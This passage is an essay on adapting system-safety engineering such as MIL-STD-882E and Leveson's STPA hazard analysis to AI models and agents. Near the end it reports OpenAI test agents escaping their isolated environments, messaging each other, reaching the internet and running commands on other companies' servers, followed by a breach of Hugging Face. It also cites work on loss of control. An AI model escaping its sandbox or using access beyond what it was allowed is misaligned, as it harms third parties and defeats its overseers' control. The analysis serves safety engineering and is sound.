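MIL-STD-882E rates software by how much control it has over dangerous hardware. A model that explains to a malicious user how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but has no connection to any equipment, would probably fall into the lowest category, "no safety impact", and need no further safety work. A generous reading might put it one category higher, as "influential". A simple program that opens a dangerous valve by itself would go into the highest category and need far more analysis, even if it could kill at most one person.

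The standard's approach makes sense for a pilot who must approve a bomb's release by software, because the pilot is a safeguard. In the pathogen example, the user wants to cause harm and is part of the danger. Counting this user as a safeguard would make the model look safer because the user, rather than the model, has to carry out the attack.

Engineers could adapt the method by asking what independent obstacles remain after the model has answered. A supplier that checks its customers before selling them biological materials would count as an obstacle, but the user's good intentions would not. When a user asks for help attacking a computer, few obstacles may remain once they have working code.

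The existing categories fit agents better, since an agent that can change a computer system without approval controls something directly. But the rating can still be wrong if engineers assume that the agent will stay in its test environment. The OpenAI agents were supposed to affect only isolated computers in their test environments, but after they escaped, they could run commands on other companies' servers. A cautious engineer would therefore rate an agent by what it could reach if its isolation failed.

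### The dispute over system safety and weapon analogies

People who want to apply system safety to AI do not necessarily want to treat AI models as weapons. Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as a problem of control, has worked on aircraft, medical devices and other complex technology. Roel Dobbe adapted her lessons for AI and later argued in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) that the field focuses too much on technical fixes and should treat organisations and rules as part of the system from the start.

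Khlaaf agrees that AI needs established safety engineering, but she distrusts AI companies' use of national security language. In a 2025 paper on what they called "safety revisionism", she and Sarah Myers West argued that talk of an arms race had helped these companies replace established safety methods with vague alternatives. They wanted military AI to meet the same risk thresholds as other defence systems. On this view, comparing AI to weapons is harmful when it gives companies a reason to hurry, but military safety standards remain useful.

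In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to a different part of the comparison. They oppose "nonproliferation" policies, which try to limit how many people can obtain powerful models, arguing that such limits would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies. They prefer to strengthen the defences of the people and institutions that attackers might target. They also point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to determine whether the email is for marketing or fraud.

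The email example is convincing because millions of people have honest reasons to ask an AI to write one. The argument is weaker for a complete attack on widely used software, because fewer people have a legitimate need for it and one successful attack could affect many people. Better defences would help in both cases, but they take time to build, and restricting access can provide some of that time.

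Researchers have begun to apply the system safety method to advanced AI. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) used Leveson's hazard analysis method. He stressed that harm can arise from events in the system around a model, even when researchers do not understand what happens inside the model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses the same approach to study how people might lose control of AI systems.

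So far the evidence that this method would prevent AI accidents is indirect. Mylius cited a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects that had probably contributed to at least four major incidents. But the study was about the reliability of an online service, not about a model that attackers were trying to misuse.

The OpenAI incident gives a more relevant reason to try Leveson's method. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what was happening. OpenAI restarted the tests, and the breach of Hugging Face followed within a week. Analyzing the model alone could not have revealed this communication failure, but Leveson's method requires engineers to examine who receives a warning and who has the authority to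 stop the work.
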